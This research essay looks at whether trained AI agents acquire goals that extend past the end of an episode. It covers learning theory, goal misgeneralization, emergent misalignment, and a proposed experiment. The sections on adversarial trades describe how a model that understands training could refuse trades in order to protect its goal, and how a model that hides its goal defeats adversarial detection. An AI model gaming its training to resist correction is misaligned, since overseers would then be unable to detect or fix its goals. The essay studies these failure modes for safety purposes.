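Bounded goals have their clearest advantage in learning from experience. Suppose the coding agent has to choose between two libraries that behave identically unless one fails. One never fails, the other has a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of failing permanently, and the agent doesn't know which is which.

| What the agent wants | Chance of success with the reliable library | Chance with the other library | Loss from choosing wrongly |
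|---|---|---|---|
| The program works for 100 days | 100% | 99% | 1 percentage point |
| The program works forever | 100% | 0% | 100 percentage points |

Testing the unreliable library for 1,000 days has less than a 10% chance of revealing a failure. For a 90% chance, the agent would have to test it for about 23,000 days, and a library that fails a hundred times less often would need to be tested for a hundred times as long. An agent that cares only about the first 100 days can choose a library at random and lose very little. The rarer the failure, the less the choice matters over those 100 days, but if the goal is for the program to work forever, the choice matters just as much however rare the failure is.

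Yang and colleagues use an example with this structure to prove a general result about "probably approximately correct" learning. This standard requires that, for any margin ε and failure rate δ, the algorithm find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose chance of meeting the goal is within ε of the best possible. The amount of experience may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the environment, and it must be enough for every environment of that size. They proved that reinforcement learning can meet this standard for a goal in temporal logic if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the agent has met the goal.

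"The tests pass at step 20" therefore qualifies, but "the tests pass at some point", "the tests always pass" and "from some point on, the tests always pass" don't. Yang and colleagues also ran existing learning algorithms on their example, and these needed far more experience as the decisive event became rarer.

This reverses the usual claim that a deadline makes a goal harder to learn, but it is a result about worst-case guarantees. Developers can recover a guarantee if they know, for instance, that no relevant event has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening. Discounted reward also has guarantees, even without an end date, because rewards in the distant future count for so little. The difficulty arises when events arbitrarily far in the future can determine the entire outcome, which isn't true of every goal without a deadline.

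More importantly, the theorem is about learning to achieve a goal that has already been specified, not about which goal a network will acquire. A model could have the goal of keeping its program working forever without knowing which library to choose, just as a company's founders can want it to last for centuries without knowing how to make that happen. During training, the model would need only enough skill to pass the tests.

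### When the rewards can't decide

Even if two goals lead to different behaviour in some training episodes, those episodes may be too rare to determine which goal is learned. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studies this with a mouse that looks for cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top left corner, so a mouse that always goes to that corner does well in most mazes. Only mazes with the cheese somewhere else penalise it.

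Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and training stops improving the mouse once its average reward is within ε of the best possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if at most a fraction ε of the training mazes distinguish the two goals, a mouse that only wants the corner can meet this threshold. It may then do badly in deployment if the cheese is usually elsewhere.

The same reasoning applies to time. Suppose training brings a coding agent within 0.02 of the best average reward, and concern for next year lowers its reward in only 1% of sessions. That concern can lower its average reward by at most 0.01, so training may not remove it. The tolerance of 0.02 is a precise version of what Carlsmith calls slack. The theorem shows only that the agent could have a far-reaching goal, not that it will. Which of the two goals it ends up with depends on the biases of the learning process.

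The closest evidence about these biases concerns limits on subject matter rather than time. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* studies language models that start giving stereotypically evil answers on many subjects after training on harmful examples from one. It finds that a model can learn to be harmful only in that subject, but that general harmfulness is a more stable and efficient solution.

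*Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a shorter account of the work, reports that the general solution fitted the training examples better, even allowing for the size of the change to the model, and held up better when the parameters were disturbed. The researchers used an extra penalty during training to keep the harm narrow. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the model went back to being harmful in general.

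If networks tend to drop the restriction "only in this subject", they might also drop "only until the end of the session". But the general solution may be easy to learn because pre-training has already given the model a coherent concept of evil, though how pre-training does this remains an open problem. The comparison is weaker if pre-training has also given the model the ordinary concept of a job that ends at handover, because the time limit is then part of that concept and not a separate restriction that the model could drop.

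### Trading reward now for results later

Developers can also influence the outcome through adversarial training, in which they look for situations that bring out an unwanted tendency and penalise it there. Carlsmith suggests offering a model chances to give up reward in the episode for something it might want more afterwards, and training it to refuse. For example, the coin-collecting model could get a choice between three coins now and one coin now with five more after the episode.

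The table shows what each choice is worth to three versions of the model. The last version understands that accepting the trade would lead training to change its goal. It expects to collect 20 more coins later if it keeps its goal and none otherwise.

| Choice | Reward in the episode | Value if it wants coins in this episode | Value if it wants coins over all time | Value if it also understands training |
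|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three coins now | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 + 20 = 23 |
| One coin now, five later | 1 | 1 | 1 + 5 = 6 | 1 + 5 = 6 |

A model whose goal is to collect coins over all time, and which doesn't understand training, takes the trade, and training penalises the choice, as with the buried coins. If the model does understand training, it refuses the trade, so training has nothing to penalise. The trade gains it three coins overall but puts 20 at risk, so it refuses whenever it estimates more than a 15% chance that accepting would change its goal.

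The remedy therefore depends on timing. Carlsmith recommends using it before a model understands its situation, and with language models that may leave developers little time. When he asked GPT-4 in 2023 what "deceptive alignment" meant, it gave him a reasonable summary. A model that starts out knowing the theory may still not recognise that it is in training, but it has less left to work out.

Even before that point, one kind of trade teaches only so much. If w is again the weight that the model gives to the period after the episode, it accepts a trade that costs c coins now and brings B coins later when

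w > c/B

The trade in the table exchanges two coins for five later ones, so only models with w above 0.4 accept it and are penalised. To penalise a model with w at 0.01, the developers would have to offer more than 200 later coins for the same two. They could instead ask for fewer coins, but then accepting would barely lower the reward, and the penalty might be too small to have an effect. They would also need to vary the delay, since a model could learn to give no weight to coins next week but still give weight to coins next year.

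Developers could automate the search for revealing trades. Abdel Sadek and colleagues recommend training against an adversary that looks for situations with high regret, which is the gap between the agent's reward and the best reward available there. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary moves the cheese away from the corner. They proved that an agent whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum earns within ε of the best possible reward in any mixture of situations the adversary could have chosen. In their grid-world experiments, existing methods of this kind were better than ordinary training at preventing the wrong goal, though they sometimes failed. For the coin collector, such an adversary could increase regret by offering very large payoffs after the episode.

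The method requires developers to create the revealing situations and score them correctly. It also stops working once a model hides its goal, because a model that refuses every trade in training has no regret there and the adversary finds nothing to correct. The proof doesn't cover deployments that the model can distinguish from every situation the adversary could produce.

If the remedy works, it also has a drawback. An agent that has learned never to give up reward for later results will choose a quick patch over a sturdier repair whenever the patch is even slightly easier, unless the agent's reward includes a forecast of how long the fix will last.

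### An experiment that would test this directly

A search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that directly compares how easily models learn goals with and without an end date. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) reports a related result, that agents trained with longer horizons did more work than some tasks needed. On one text-editing task, an agent trained with an 8K horizon succeeded in five of eight attempts and took 13 rounds on average, while one trained with a 16K horizon succeeded in three of eight and took about 23 rounds. On another task, the 16K agent often wrote a working script, noticed a minor formatting problem and broke the script while trying to fix it. The length of the training examples evidently affected when these agents stopped working, but that doesn't show whether they cared about anything after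 the task.

A direct test could borrow the method of the work on narrow misalignment. Suppose researchers train a small language model to run a simulated greenhouse in sessions of 20 steps:

1. They teach the model how plants grow, including after step 20. Otherwise it might ignore later harvests simply because it doesn't know about them.
2. They make two copies and offer both of them trades between harvests before and after step 20. They reward one copy for refusing these trades and the other for accepting them.
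3. They train both copies further on sessions without any trades, in which the two goals earn the same reward.
4. They offer trades again without updating the models, and vary the size and delay of the later harvest. The smallest harvest that a copy accepts gives an estimate of w for each delay.

If the copy that had learned to refuse trades starts accepting them while the other copy doesn't change, the network drifts towards goals without an end date, which would be good evidence for the default argument. The opposite drift would be evidence against it. If neither copy changes, the network has no strong tendency towards either kind of goal, and whatever it learned earlier is likely to persist.

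The researchers would also need a comparison with a limit unrelated to time, such as a goal that covers only the plants in one of two greenhouses. If networks lose that limit just as quickly, they tend to lose restrictions in general, not just deadlines. And the model would have to be too simple to understand that it was in training.
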